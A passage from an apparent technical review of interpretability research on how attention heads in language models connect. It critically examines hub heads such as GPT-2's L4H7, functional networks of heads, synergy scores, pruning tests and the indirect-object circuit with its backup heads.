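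The results for value connections are much weaker. The Projection Kernel came fourth of five in GPT-2 small, and in Qwen2 it barely beat a random ranking. Among the 20 strongest value connections in GPT-2 small, only one joined two labelled heads. This matters because value connections are the evidence that L4H7 receives input from many heads.

The test is also indirect, because it checks whether high-scoring pairs contain labelled heads, not whether those heads communicate. L4H7 has no label from this task, so the test counts its appearance in the ranking as a mistake. A measure could also do fairly well just by favouring late layers, since 13 of the 36 heads in the last three layers have labels.

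Some individual connections are more convincing. The strongest query connections include those from the S-inhibition head L8H10 to the name mover L9H6 and two of its backups, which matches earlier research. The strongest key connections run from previous-token heads such as L4H11 to induction heads, and Wang also ranks L4H11 as the top writer into the keys of every induction head. But the known connections from heads that detect repeated names to the keys of the S-inhibition heads don't appear even among the top 30.

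### Inlet and outlet scores

L4H7 first stood out in the diagram of the strongest connections, where it had many links on both sides. Yamagiwa and colleagues then defined two scores to find heads like it.

The inlet score measures how often a head is the best reader of earlier heads. For each earlier head, find the later head that overlaps most with its output. That later head receives the value of the overlap, and the other candidates receive nothing. The outlet score works the other way round. For each later head, find the earlier head whose output it overlaps with most, and credit the overlap to that earlier head. Both scores have separate versions for queries, keys and values. With $\omega$ standing for one of these three,

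$$\mathrm{Inlet}_\omega(h) = \sum_{\substack{h' \text{ earlier, whose}\\ \text{best reader is } h}} \mathrm{PK}_\omega(h', h), \qquad \mathrm{Outlet}_\omega(h) = \sum_{\substack{h' \text{ later, whose}\\ \text{best writer is } h}} \mathrm{PK}_\omega(h, h')$$

Suppose that heads A, B and C come before heads D and E, and that their overlaps are as follows:

| | Read by D | Read by E |
|---|---|---|
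| Written by A | 12 | 11 |
| Written by B | 10 | 9 |
| Written by C | 6 | 14 |

D is the best reader of A and B, so its inlet score is 12 + 10 = 22. E is the best reader of only C, so it scores 14, even though its overlaps add up to 34 and D's add up to 28. On the outgoing side, A scores 12 and C scores 14. B scores 0 because it is not the best writer for either later head, although it overlaps with both.

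These scores can therefore exaggerate small differences. They also combine the number of overlaps with their strength, so a head could score 200 from ten overlaps of 20 or twenty of 10.

### Where L4H7 ranks

L4H7 has the highest inlet score for values (228, ahead of L11H3 at 181) and the highest outlet score for keys (264, ahead of the previous-token head L4H11 at 192). It ranks third for outgoing connections to both queries and values. L4H7 isn't in the top ten for incoming connections to its own queries or keys, so the weights suggest that other heads influence what it copies more than where it attends.

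L4H7 meets the two-sided definition of a hub, but other heads also rank highly on both sides. L8H10 ranks fourth for both incoming and outgoing query connections. L5H2 ranks fourth for incoming values and fifth for outgoing queries.

The leading inlet heads are mostly in the middle and late layers, and the leading outlet heads are mostly in the early and middle layers, broadly in line with what Wang found for receiving and broadcasting heads. This is partly because the scores are not corrected for depth. If best matches fell at random, a last-layer head would be the best reader of 3.0 earlier heads on average, compared with only 0.43 for a layer-4 head. A first-layer head would be the best writer for 3.0 later heads, compared with 0.94 for a layer-4 head. L4H7 is therefore at a disadvantage in both rankings, so its high ranks are unlikely to be due to its position. Its inlet score of 228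 means that it is the best reader of at least four heads, because each overlap can be at most 64.

Yamagiwa and colleagues designed the scores after noticing L4H7, so its first-place rankings mostly confirm what the diagram had already shown. The results in a second model are a fairer test.

### Is L4H7 an identity head?

An identity head attends almost only to the current position. Yamagiwa and colleagues suspected from the weights that L4H7 might be one. To check, they ran the model on 128 sequences, each with 100 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and measured the average share of attention that each head gave to the current position.

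Several heads in the first two layers had scores near 1, led by L0H3 at 0.966. L4H7 came sixth at 0.358. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score about a twelfth of that, so the prediction from the weights had some success. But L4H7 gave nearly two-thirds of its attention to other tokens, so it is only loosely an identity head.

An average of 0.358 could come from a head that puts all its attention on the current token at about a third of positions, or from one that puts part of its attention there at every position. If most of the remaining attention goes to the first token, whose value vector is usually small, L4H7 would still write mainly about its own position. The published scores don't distinguish these possibilities, and the head may behave differently on random tokens than on ordinary text.

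The link between identity heads and hubs is also weaker than it first appears. Yamagiwa and colleagues label the ten highest-scoring heads as identity heads, including L3H0, which scores only 0.163. L3H0 therefore counts as one of the identity heads with a high outlet score, although it is better known for attending to earlier copies of the current token. The clearest identity head, L0H3, isn't in the top ten for any kind of outgoing connection.

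BLOOM-560M has a similar mixture. L6H3, with an identity score of 0.638, has the highest outlet score for keys (627, against 412 for the next head) and ranks sixth for incoming values. L5H2, with an identity score of 0.490, ranks third for incoming values and fifth for outgoing queries. These two heads support the idea that heads like GPT-2's L4H7 exist in other models. However, BLOOM's strongest identity head, L7H8, appears on none of the lists, while L17H8, which is not among the top ten identity heads, ranks second for incoming values and third for outgoing queries. So attending to its own position isn't enough to make a head a hub and, on these scores, isn't necessary either.

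### How a relay would work

Attending to the current position may seem pointless, because the information there is already available. Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest that such a head could act as a relay. To see how, split a head's output at position $i$ into what it takes from that position and what it takes from earlier ones:

$$o_i = A_{ii}\, W_{OV}\, x_i + \sum_{j<i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

For a perfect identity head, $A_{ii}$ is 1 and the sum disappears. The head no longer moves information between tokens. It applies one fixed matrix to the residual stream at each position, and could pass on information as follows:

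1. Several earlier heads write their results into the stream at position $i$.
2. The identity head's value matrix picks out the directions they wrote in.
3. Because the head attends only to position $i$, it does not mix these results with content from other tokens.
4. Its output matrix writes the results back at the same position, in directions that many later heads read.
5. Later heads use the rewritten version in their queries, keys or values.

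L4H7's scores fit this sequence. Its high inlet score for values corresponds to the second step, and its high outlet scores to the fourth and fifth. Its outlet score for keys is the largest, which suggests that L4H7 may help later heads decide whether to attend to a position. If so, it would label a position partly with information already there, unlike a previous-token head, which uses the token before.

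However, the inlet and outlet scores compare L4H7's value matrix with earlier heads and its output matrix with later heads, but neither measures how the two matrices connect inside the head. The directions L4H7 reads from earlier heads might contribute almost nothing to the directions later heads read from it. L4H7 would then have many connections on each side but pass little between them. Researchers could check this from the weights by multiplying an earlier head's output matrix, L4H7's $W_{OV}$ and a later head's key matrix, then comparing the result with the same product for other heads in layer 4.

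Squaring the cosines also removes their signs. A head that reads a direction and writes its opposite would partly erase the information, yet it would have the same inlet and outlet scores as a head that reinforced it.

### What L4H7 could add to the residual stream

The main objection to the relay idea is that the residual stream already carries information forward, so later heads don't need L4H7 to deliver it. Yamagiwa and colleagues raise this objection themselves and leave open how much L4H7 contributes beyond what the stream provides.

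The algebra makes the objection stronger. After a perfect identity head has acted, the stream at position $i$ contains $x_i + W_{OV}\,x_i$. Leaving out normalisation and the other components, a later head with key matrix $W_K'$ computes the key

$$W_K'\,(x_i + W_{OV}\, x_i) = W_K'\,(I + W_{OV})\, x_i$$

The product $W_K'(I + W_{OV})$ has the same shape as $W_K'$, so the later head could have learned that matrix directly and produced the same key without the relay.

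A relay might still be useful in practice. If many later heads need the same information, one shared translation could be easier to learn than a separate one for each head. L4H7 could also amplify a weak signal so that it stands out from the rest of the stream, or preserve a copy that remains after another component cancels the original. The Projection Kernel cannot distinguish these possibilities because it does not measure strength or sign.

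Yamagiwa and colleagues did not ablate L4H7, and a brief search found no later study that did. Replacing the head's output with an average would show whether the model depends on the head, but not whether the head acts as a relay. To test that, an experimenter could remove only the part of L4H7's output that comes from earlier heads, while leaving those heads' original contributions in the stream. If later heads then attended to different places, L4H7 would be adding something they do not get directly from the earlier heads. Repeating the intervention on other layer-4 heads would show whether the effect was unusual.

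### Feed-forward parts and newer models

The analysis leaves out the feed-forward layers, although they supply part of L4H7's input. L4H7 might mainly pass on their output, and the earlier heads might just happen to write in similar directions. Information could also travel from an earlier head to L4H7 through a feed-forward layer, which a comparison between pairs of heads would miss.

All three models have fewer than a billion parameters, and the hub analysis covers only two of them. The third, Qwen2, uses grouped-query attention, a common design in recent models in which several heads share key and value matrices. Each of its layers has 14 query heads but only two sets of keys and values. The seven heads that share a set therefore have identical overlaps with any earlier writer, and if they are its best readers, they tie and all receive full credit. Yamagiwa and colleagues left Qwen2 out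 of the search for hubs for this reason. Treating each shared key or value matrix as a single reader would remove these ties, but a hub found that way would be a group of heads.

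## Networks of heads that are active together

Several studies from 2026 link heads whose activity is related, rather than comparing their weights as the Projection Kernel does, and look for structure in the resulting functional network.

### Building the network

This method comes from brain imaging, where correlating regions and keeping the strongest links is only the first stage. As *A mechanistic model of connector hubs, modularity, and cognition* (2018) describes, researchers then use an algorithm to sort the regions into communities, and calculate how evenly each region divides its links among those communities.

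The researchers behind *Looking Inside LLMs* built their network of attention heads as follows:

1. They gave a model 400 questions from DRE-Bench, a test of abstract reasoning, and recorded each head's query vector at every token of its answers.
2. They averaged these vectors over each answer, which left one vector per head per question.
3. For each pair of heads, they calculated canonical correlations $\rho_q$ between the two sets of vectors, one for each shared direction of variation and each between 0 and 1.
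4. They combined these into a similarity score, $S_{ij} = \sum_q \operatorname{atanh}(\rho_q)$, and kept the 25% of pairs with the highest scores as links.

The function $\operatorname{atanh}$ rises steeply near 1, so close matches count for much more than loose ones.

The score uses only queries, so two linked heads may have similar queries but write quite different outputs. The links also have no direction, so they cannot be used to tell receiving heads from broadcasting ones.

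Some of the similarity is due to chance. With 400 questions, two unrelated heads that each vary in 100 directions would have a largest canonical correlation of about 0.87, because the method can combine so many directions. The score is a sum over directions, so a head whose queries vary in more of them may gain links for that reason alone. The researchers acknowledge that the total depends on the number of directions, but they do not compare it with the total expected by chance.

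Real heads also share a lot of information. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) predicted each head's activity from that of other heads in the same or earlier layers, using three models with 7 to 10 billion parameters. On average, five other heads accounted for 76% of the variation in a head's key vectors. Because heads overlap this much, a strong link between two of them is weak evidence that they communicate.

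### The small-world index

A small-world network has tightly connected local groups and short paths between distant points. Some neuroscientists have associated this pattern in brain networks with higher intelligence, so the researchers looked for it in language models.

They measured local grouping with the clustering coefficient $C$. If a head has four neighbours, six links among those neighbours are possible. If three of them exist, the head's coefficient is 0.5, and $C$ is the average over all heads. They measured path length with global efficiency $E$, the average of one divided by the number of steps between two heads. The small-world index compares both with random networks in which each head keeps its number of links:

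$$\mathrm{SWI} = \frac{C}{C_{\mathrm{rand}}} \cdot \frac{E}{E_{\mathrm{rand}}}$$

At this density the second ratio cannot be much greater than 1. A quarter of all pairs are one step apart and the rest are at least two steps apart, so efficiency cannot exceed $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.625$. A random network of several hundred heads comes close to that limit. An index well above 1 must therefore come mainly from clustering.

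The index rose with performance in six Qwen and Llama models. On the easier of two sets of questions, it ranged from 0.92 for Llama-3.2-1B to 1.82 for Qwen3-14B, and models with a higher index made smaller errors in predicting the correct answers. But the index also rose with model size, apart from two models that both have 8 billion parameters, so anything that grows with size would show the same correlation. When the models are ranked by their index on these questions, the gap between each model and the next is also smaller than the spread across three random seeds for at least one of the two.

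In Pythia-6.9B, the small-world index increased over training as the errors fell. But 12 of the 14 published values for that model and both values for Llama-3.2-1B are below 1, which means that those networks are less small-world than random ones by the study's measure.

### Core and bridge scores

The more relevant result for hubs concerns individual heads. After sorting the heads into communities with a standard algorithm called Louvain, the researchers gave each head two scores. The core score is the share of a head's total link weight that stays within its own community. The bridge score measures how evenly the weight is spread over all communities. If $p_k$ is the share of the weight that goes to community $k$,

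$$\mathrm{Bridge} = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

Suppose a network has four communities:

| Link weight to own community and three others | Core score | Bridge score |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 80%, 20%, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Neuroscientists call the bridge score the participation coefficient and use it to distinguish types of hub. *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) distinguishes connector hubs, which link communities, from provincial hubs, which have strong influence within their own community and little outside it. This classification also requires a measure of how strongly a region is connected within its community, which core and bridge scores cannot provide because both are proportions. A head whose only link is inside its community has a core score of 1 and a bridge score of 0, and so does a head with a hundred links that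 are all inside its community.

The researchers estimated each head's importance by calculating how much a tiny change in the size of its output would alter the error on the answer. In Llama-3.2-3B, 89.3% of the most important quarter of heads had a bridge score at or below the median, compared with 36.9% of the rest. Core scores were above the median for 49.4% of the most important quarter and 23.8% of the rest.

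The bridge result is the opposite of what we would expect if the most important heads were connector hubs, which link many communities. This is evidence against that idea, at least in this network and on this measure of importance. The study doesn't rule out provincial hubs, because it doesn't report how many links the important heads have.

### Problems with the scores

Some heads may have no links left after the researchers discard the weaker 75% of pairs. The printed formulas add a tiny constant to the denominators to avoid dividing by zero, so every share $p_k$ is zero for a head without links. Its core score is then 0 and its bridge score is 1, the highest possible, whereas a head connected evenly to four communities has a bridge score of 0.75. The study gives no separate rule for heads without links.

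A later study by some of the same researchers, *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), found that 2.8% to 9.4% of heads in four larger models had no links at the same 25% density. Louvain put each of these heads in a community of its own. To avoid this, the researchers assigned communities using a separate network in which every head has at least one neighbour.

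Isolated heads probably don't explain the whole bridge result. If 9.4% of Llama-3.2-3B's 672 heads were isolated and all of those were unimportant, removing them would raise the low-bridge share among the remaining unimportant heads from 36.9% to only about 42%. The number of isolated heads could differ, though, because Niyigaba and colleagues built their networks from head outputs rather than queries.

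The high-core shares are puzzlingly low. They average 30.2% when weighted by group size, but a split at the median should put half of all heads above it unless many are tied. The low-bridge shares average 50.0% with the same weighting, as expected. At least 134 heads would need to have exactly the median core score to bring the high-core average down to 30.2%.

Isolated heads can't explain the published core figures, even though they would all have a core score of 0. For the median to be 0, about 70% of heads would need a core score of 0. If those were the isolated heads, they would also all have the maximum bridge score of 1. The median bridge score would then be 1, and every head in the model would count as low-bridge. The core figures therefore don't follow from the printed definitions in any obvious way, and the bridge result is safer than the core result.

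### The pruning test

To test whether low-bridge, high-core heads support performance, the researchers used the scores to decide where to remove weights from a model. Their method, Small-World Allocation, ranks the heads by each score, scales the ranks to run from 0 to 1, and gives head $i$ a pruning priority of

$$p_i = \tilde B_i\,(1 - \tilde C_i)$$

where $\tilde B_i$ and $\tilde C_i$ are its bridge and core ranks. Heads with high priority lose more of their weights. The average priority in each layer also determines how many weights the whole layer loses, including its feed-forward part.

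The method gave lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error on ordinary text) than the alternatives in all six models. In Llama-3.2-3B with 70% of weights removed, it reduced perplexity from 70.7 to around 50, regardless of which of three question sets was used to identify the network.

The head scores did not help on their own in Qwen3-8B with 70% of its weights removed. Wanda and SparseGPT are existing methods for choosing which weights to remove once the amount is set.

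| How the pruning was distributed | Perplexity with Wanda | Perplexity with SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 71.10 | 30.05 |
| By head scores only | 97.55 | 40.07 |
| By layer scores only | 58.29 | 30.31 |
| By both | 52.56 | 20.10 |

Using only the head scores was worse than spreading the pruning evenly. The layer scores helped with Wanda, but a rival method that ignores the network and prunes later layers more heavily did slightly better, at 57.31. The table suggests that much of the benefit depends on which layers the method spares, although *Looking Inside LLMs* presents the combined result as support for the role of low-bridge heads. Shuffling the scores among heads in the same layer would show whether the individual scores add anything.

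### Synergy and redundancy

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, built a different kind of functional network. They used a framework called partial information decomposition to link heads according to what each pair predicts together.

Two coins illustrate the main distinction. Suppose the coins always match and we want to predict a number that is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Either coin gives the answer, so the two carry one bit of redundant information. Now suppose the coins are independent and the number is 1 only when they differ, a rule known as XOR. One coin alone tells us nothing, but both together tell us everything, so they carry one bit of synergy. In general, the information that two sources carry about a target $Y$ splits into four parts:

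$$I(Y; X_1, X_2) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Unq}_1 + \mathrm{Unq}_2 + \mathrm{Syn}$$

The two middle terms are what only one source provides.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues had models generate 100 tokens for each of sixty prompts, which ranged from grammar corrections to creative writing. At every token, they recorded the length of each head's output vector. For each pair of heads, they then measured how well the two current lengths predict the two lengths at the next token. Their synergy score counts information that the two heads carry only in combination, both now and at the next token. Their redundancy score counts the same information carried by each head separately at both times.

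They averaged these scores over all of a head's partners, ranked the heads on each average, and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. A head's average synergy is effectively its total link strength in the synergy network, so the heads at the top of the resulting ranking are somewhat like hubs. But a head can also rank highly because its redundancy is low, even if its synergy is ordinary. The links in this network also have no direction.

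### What the synergy score may be picking up

Using only the length of a head's output vector discards its content, so two outputs of equal length look identical even if they point in opposite directions. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The four-part split also needs a rule for measuring redundancy. Riedl and Rosas (2026) say in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the study used the smaller of the two amounts of information that the sources carry about the target. They warn that this rule may not suit every kind of data and that researchers disagree about the alternatives. They also note that the scores cover only pairs of heads. Rosas is also an author of the study.

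The minimum rule can indicate synergy where nothing interacts. For example, if the target is the pair of results from two independent coins, each coin carries one bit about the target, and together they carry two. The rule counts one bit as redundant and the other as synergistic, although each coin gives information only about its own result.

The calculation for heads has a similar structure, because the target is the next state of both heads. If two heads were independent and each one's output length perfectly predicted its own next value, applying the rule across time would give a high synergy score and a redundancy score of zero. A highly ranked head might therefore combine information, or its output length might just follow a predictable pattern that few other heads share.

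### A core in the middle layers

In the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, the heads with the highest ranks were mostly in the middle layers, while the early and late layers were more redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found the same pattern in DeepSeek V2 Lite when they analysed its experts, the feed-forward blocks the model chooses among for each token. The pattern was absent in randomly initialised models, so it depends on training.

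The researchers call the middle-layer group a synergistic core. They compare it to a similar core in the human brain, which includes regions that some neuroscientists associate with a "global workspace" where separate streams of information meet.

The network built from synergy scores had higher global efficiency than the one built from redundancy scores, meaning that strong connections provided short routes between most heads. The redundancy network had higher modularity, meaning that its links were concentrated within separate groups. This fits the idea of a core that integrates information and a periphery of more specialised groups. But both networks contain all the heads, so the comparison is between two kinds of link, not two sets of heads.

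Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found a similar concentration in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems. They used the same signal and almost the same scores, so their result supports the pattern but does not establish what the scores mean. When they analysed only the feed-forward parts, however, the scores shifted gradually with depth instead of peaking sharply in the middle.

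Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, apparently reached the opposite conclusion. He recorded which positions each head attended to most in 500 mathematics problems and reported redundancy in every group of three heads he tested in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama.

However, the BERT values suggest that the measure had reached its limit. Nearly every pair of heads shared 6.215 units of information, which is the natural logarithm of 500. Any two heads would get this value if each had a different attention pattern on every problem, even if they were unrelated. Bouchaffra's result is therefore weak evidence against a synergistic core.

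### Removing, disturbing and training the core

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested the core in three ways. First, they switched off heads one by one, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from the intact model's. Both versions read the same text at each step, so early differences could not accumulate. In all four models tested, the output changed more when they removed the most synergistic components first than when they removed components in random order.

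They then added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of heads and tested the models on problems from the MATH benchmark. Accuracy fell more than when they disturbed random heads, and it fell least when they disturbed the most redundant heads. Zhang and colleagues found the same order when they removed heads from Gemma3-12B.

In the third test, they used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Training the more synergistic half gave better results than training a random half, by about 1.4 times the spread between runs, and better results than training the more redundant half, by about 5 times the spread. With five runs per condition, the first difference is modest. Much of the second may arise because the redundant heads are a poor choice to train, rather than because the synergistic heads are special. With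 supervised training on worked solutions, the three groups did not differ significantly.

These experiments provide causal evidence that the highly ranked heads matter as a group, but not that they matter because they integrate information. The random comparison sets came from all layers, while the synergistic sets came mostly from the middle layers. If the middle layers are important for some other reason, many ways of selecting heads there would produce similar damage. Comparing each set with random heads from the same layers, as Wang did when he froze a community in GPT-2 small, would separate the two explanations.

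### Do the two studies conflict?

*Looking Inside LLMs* associates importance with heads whose links stay within one community, while Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues associate it with heads that appear to integrate information from across the network. The studies measured different things at almost every step, so the apparent contradiction between their findings may not be real.

| | *Looking Inside LLMs* | Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues |
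|---|---|---|
| Activity recorded | Query vectors, averaged over each answer | Length of each head's output at every token |
| Basis for a link | The heads' queries vary together | The pair jointly predicts its next state |
| Heads that appear important | Those with links concentrated in few communities | Those with high synergy and low redundancy |
| Test of importance | Estimated effect of a tiny change to one head | Damage from removing or disturbing many heads |

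The type of link matters most. In the XOR example, neither coin is correlated with the result, although together they determine it completely. If three heads behaved like the two coins and the result, a network based on linear similarity would contain no links between them, and the third head might appear isolated even though it depended entirely on the other two. Similarity links are closer to redundancy, and the redundancy network of Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also divides into groups. A head could therefore have a low bridge score in a similarity network and still play a large role in integrating information.

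The two results could also differ because they are based on different signals. Several heads might use similar queries and form a tight community, while the lengths of their outputs vary independently from token to token. They could then have low bridge scores and still rank as synergistic.

If similarity links mainly reflect redundancy, heads in a group of similar heads should be easy to replace, but the small-world study rates them as important. Its method of estimating importance may explain this. If ten heads write the same useful signal, a small change to any of them slightly affects the answer, so all ten can receive a substantial score even though the model might still perform well if any one were removed. A head with a low bridge score may also have very few links, so it isn't necessarily similar to many others.

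Both findings could also depend largely on depth. The synergy ranking favours the middle layers, and the layer scores accounted for much of the benefit in the pruning test with Wanda. To find out whether the studies disagree about the same heads, researchers would need to calculate both sets of scores in one model on the same prompts, then remove low-bridge heads and synergistic heads from matching layers.

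### Testing communities by removing them

Neither study tested whether the communities do a particular job. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) tested this in three models with about one billion active parameters each. Xu recorded each head's highest attention weight on each of 2,000 examples and marked the head as active when that weight was above the head's median. He then estimated how closely each pair of heads was associated after accounting for all the other heads, grouped the heads by these associations, and removed one group at a time.

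Xu gives two reasons why heads might be active together without forming a functional circuit. They might respond to the same input, or they might all add a signal that the rest of the model cancels out. Removing the group helps to show whether it does necessary work.

In Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, removing the chosen groups of heads damaged predictions more than removing random groups of the same size. One group contained five heads in the first layer of OLMo, all of which attended mainly to the current token. Removing them raised the error on a copying task by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for random sets from the same layer. But the intact model gave the right answer only 1% of the time, so there was very little copying ability to damage.

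Those five heads are in the same layer, so their association can't come from one head passing its output to another. They may work in parallel and supply later heads with related information.

The result was different in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Xu found a group of heads that were associated with each other well beyond the level he obtained from random divisions of the data, but removing the group improved the model's predictions. A clear community in a functional network can therefore be useless to the model, or even slightly harmful, on the text used to find it. Xu did not report any hubs within or between the communities.

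### Adding direction to the links

An experimenter can add direction to the links in a functional network by changing one head and measuring the response in later ones. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, did this for three heads and one later point in the residual stream in each of five models. They let everything in between respond to the change, so the measured responses include indirect effects.

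One experiment used pairs of prompts with the same facts but different questions. Each prompt stated which arrows existed between points A, B and C. One question was whether there was a path from A to C through B, and the other was whether there was a direct arrow from A to C.

How the heads influenced one another depended on the question. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, switching from the path question to the direct-arrow question more than doubled the first head's influence on the third, from 0.0107 to 0.0238 on a standardised scale. Its influence on the second head went from −0.0145 to almost zero. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the researchers could change which fact the model used by editing its early activity and leaving the prompt unchanged. The same later heads then responded to different facts and affected one another differently.

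If influence changes this much between two simple questions, a head could be a hub in one task and peripheral in another. A network averaged over hundreds of questions would hide that difference. Four points per model are too few to search for hubs, but the approach could extend to every head, because one run shows how all later heads respond to a change. Gemma-2-9B has 672 heads, so testing a positive and a negative change to each would take 1,344 runs per prompt.

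## What interventions show about specialists, integrating heads and backups

The most detailed causal account of heads working together covers one task in GPT-2 small, the indirect-object task. The model has to complete a sentence such as "After Anna and Peter had lunch, Peter handed the bill to" with "Anna". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified specialists that detect the repeated name, heads that take in the specialists' signal, and heads that use it to pick the answer.

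### From the repeated name to the answer

The circuit contains 26 heads, and its main steps are as follows:

1. At "had", previous-token heads record that the token before it was "Peter".
2. At the second "Peter", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "Peter". Induction heads attend to "had", because it follows the first "Peter". Both write the position of the first "Peter" into the residual stream.
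3. At "to", four S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) attend to the second "Peter" and copy this information to the end of the sentence.
4. Name-mover heads, also at "to", use the information in their queries. They attend less to "Peter" and more to "Anna", and copy "Anna" into the prediction.

An induction head at the second "Peter" would normally help predict "had", but in this circuit its output acts as a pointer to an earlier position.

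Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher score in 99.3% of them.

They also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When they added a sentence that mentioned the right name again, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the added sentence mentioned the wrong name instead, the error rate was 0.4%.

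### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate one head's direct effect on another:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and save what each head writes.
2. Run it on a version with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats, and save those outputs too.
3. Run the original again, but change one sender's contribution to one receiver. The receiver gets what the sender wrote in the second run, while the other heads before it keep their original outputs.
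4. Let everything after the receiver respond, and measure the change in the logit difference.

If $x$ is the receiver's normal input and $\Delta_h$ is what the sender wrote, the receiver now gets

$$x' = x - \Delta_h^{\text{original}} + \Delta_h^{\text{new names}}$$

plus any resulting change in the feed-forward parts between the two heads. A path that counts as direct can therefore still run through a feed-forward part.

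An experimenter can make this change to the receiver's queries, keys or values alone, which tests each kind of composition separately. Wang and colleagues used this method to work backwards from the output. Three name movers (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) had the largest positive effects on the answer. L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10 had the most influence on the name movers' queries, and the researchers called them S-inhibition heads. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "Peter" and less to "Anna".

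The S-inhibition heads in turn depended mainly on their values, which came from two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads. Patching those four heads with outputs from sentences where the repeated name was in a different place did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching them with outputs from sentences with different names in the same places did less than 8% as much, so the information these four heads supply is almost entirely about position.

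### Are the S-inhibition heads hubs?

The S-inhibition heads are a tested case of integrating heads, because interventions provide evidence for both their incoming and outgoing connections. But the two kinds of specialist that feed them supply much the same information. Receiving it from both may make the signal more reliable without adding to what either kind could supply alone.

The S-inhibition heads also pass on the identity of the repeated name, and the name movers respond to it, though less than to the position. Since the specialists contribute little to the identity information, it probably comes from the token embedding at the second "Peter". If so, an S-inhibition head combines two pieces of information, but only one comes from earlier heads.

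Each S-inhibition head has only a handful of tested connections, all in one type of sentence. That isn't enough to call it a hub.

L8H10 also ranked fourth for both incoming and outgoing query connections in Yamagiwa and colleagues' comparison of weights. The outgoing connections fit the circuit, since S-inhibition heads affect the name movers' queries. But Wang and colleagues found no significant direct effect on the S-inhibition heads' own queries, so the circuit doesn't explain the incoming connections. L8H10 may use those in some other task, or the weights may match even though the head never uses the signal.

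### Ranking the heads that feed each role

A more recent method recovers most of the same connections without changing the model's activity. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) run the model once, hold its attention patterns fixed, and divide the credit for the answer among the components that produced it. They then repeat the division for each of those components until they reach the input.

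Suppose a head at position $i$ attends to position $j$. On the query side, an earlier component $c$ receives the share

$$\frac{\Delta_c(i)^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}$$

where the denominator is the unscaled attention score and the numerator is the part of it that $c$ supplied. The actual method adds a safeguard for cases where positive and negative shares nearly cancel. Keys and values have similar formulas, and each of the three routes gets a third of the credit.

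Chen and colleagues started from each role in the circuit and ranked the heads that fed it, using 100 sentences.

| Input | Expected source | Median rank, first layer excluded | Median rank, all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers' queries | S-inhibition heads | 1 | 3 |
| S-inhibition heads' values | Duplicate-token heads | 1 | 1 |
| S-inhibition heads' values | Induction heads | 2 | 5 |
| Induction heads' keys | Previous-token heads | 3 | 7 |

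The S-inhibition heads ranked only tenth among the sources of the name movers' keys, so the method also distinguishes the kind of composition.

A head's output can contribute to many later heads without carrying any information about the task, so a wide contribution isn't enough to identify a hub. Heads in the first layer receive a lot of credit whether or not a name repeats. L0H8 received 13.3% of the credit passed back from the name movers in the normal sentences and 13.6% when all the names were different. By contrast, the share of credit passed back from the S-inhibition heads to L3H0, a duplicate-token head, fell from 4.4% to 0.2%. Chen and colleagues compare the first-layer heads to a bias term, a constant that the model adds to every input.

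Chen and colleagues also tested whether a component's total influence on later heads predicts the damage from cutting it off. They subtracted its output from the input of every later attention layer but left it in place for the feed-forward layers. In five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between influence and damage within a layer averaged 0.72 to 0.86. However, they tested only about five components per layer. The influence score also increases with the size of a component's output, so the correlation could arise partly because removing larger vectors does more harm.

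### Narrow channels inside a head

A connection between two heads may use only a few of the 64 directions available to each. One way to find them is singular value decomposition, which splits a head's query-key matrix into separate pairs of directions:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_j)$$

Each term raises the attention score when the current position has a large component along $u_k$ and the other position has one of the same sign along $v_k$. If two or three terms supply most of the score, the head is responding to a low-rank signal.

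*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Franco and colleagues (2026) used this decomposition to trace signals in the indirect-object task. Circuits for individual prompts fell into families that depended on the wording. A name mover head could keep its role across wordings while the signals inside it changed completely.

If so, a head with many connections might carry several unrelated signals at different times without combining them. A test for hubs therefore needs to measure which signals reach a head together, as well as how many heads can send it signals.

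### Backup heads

To check that they had found every name mover, Wang and colleagues removed all the known ones at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They labelled the eight most influential of these heads "backup name movers". Before the removal, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, while the rest had behaved differently, including one that seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

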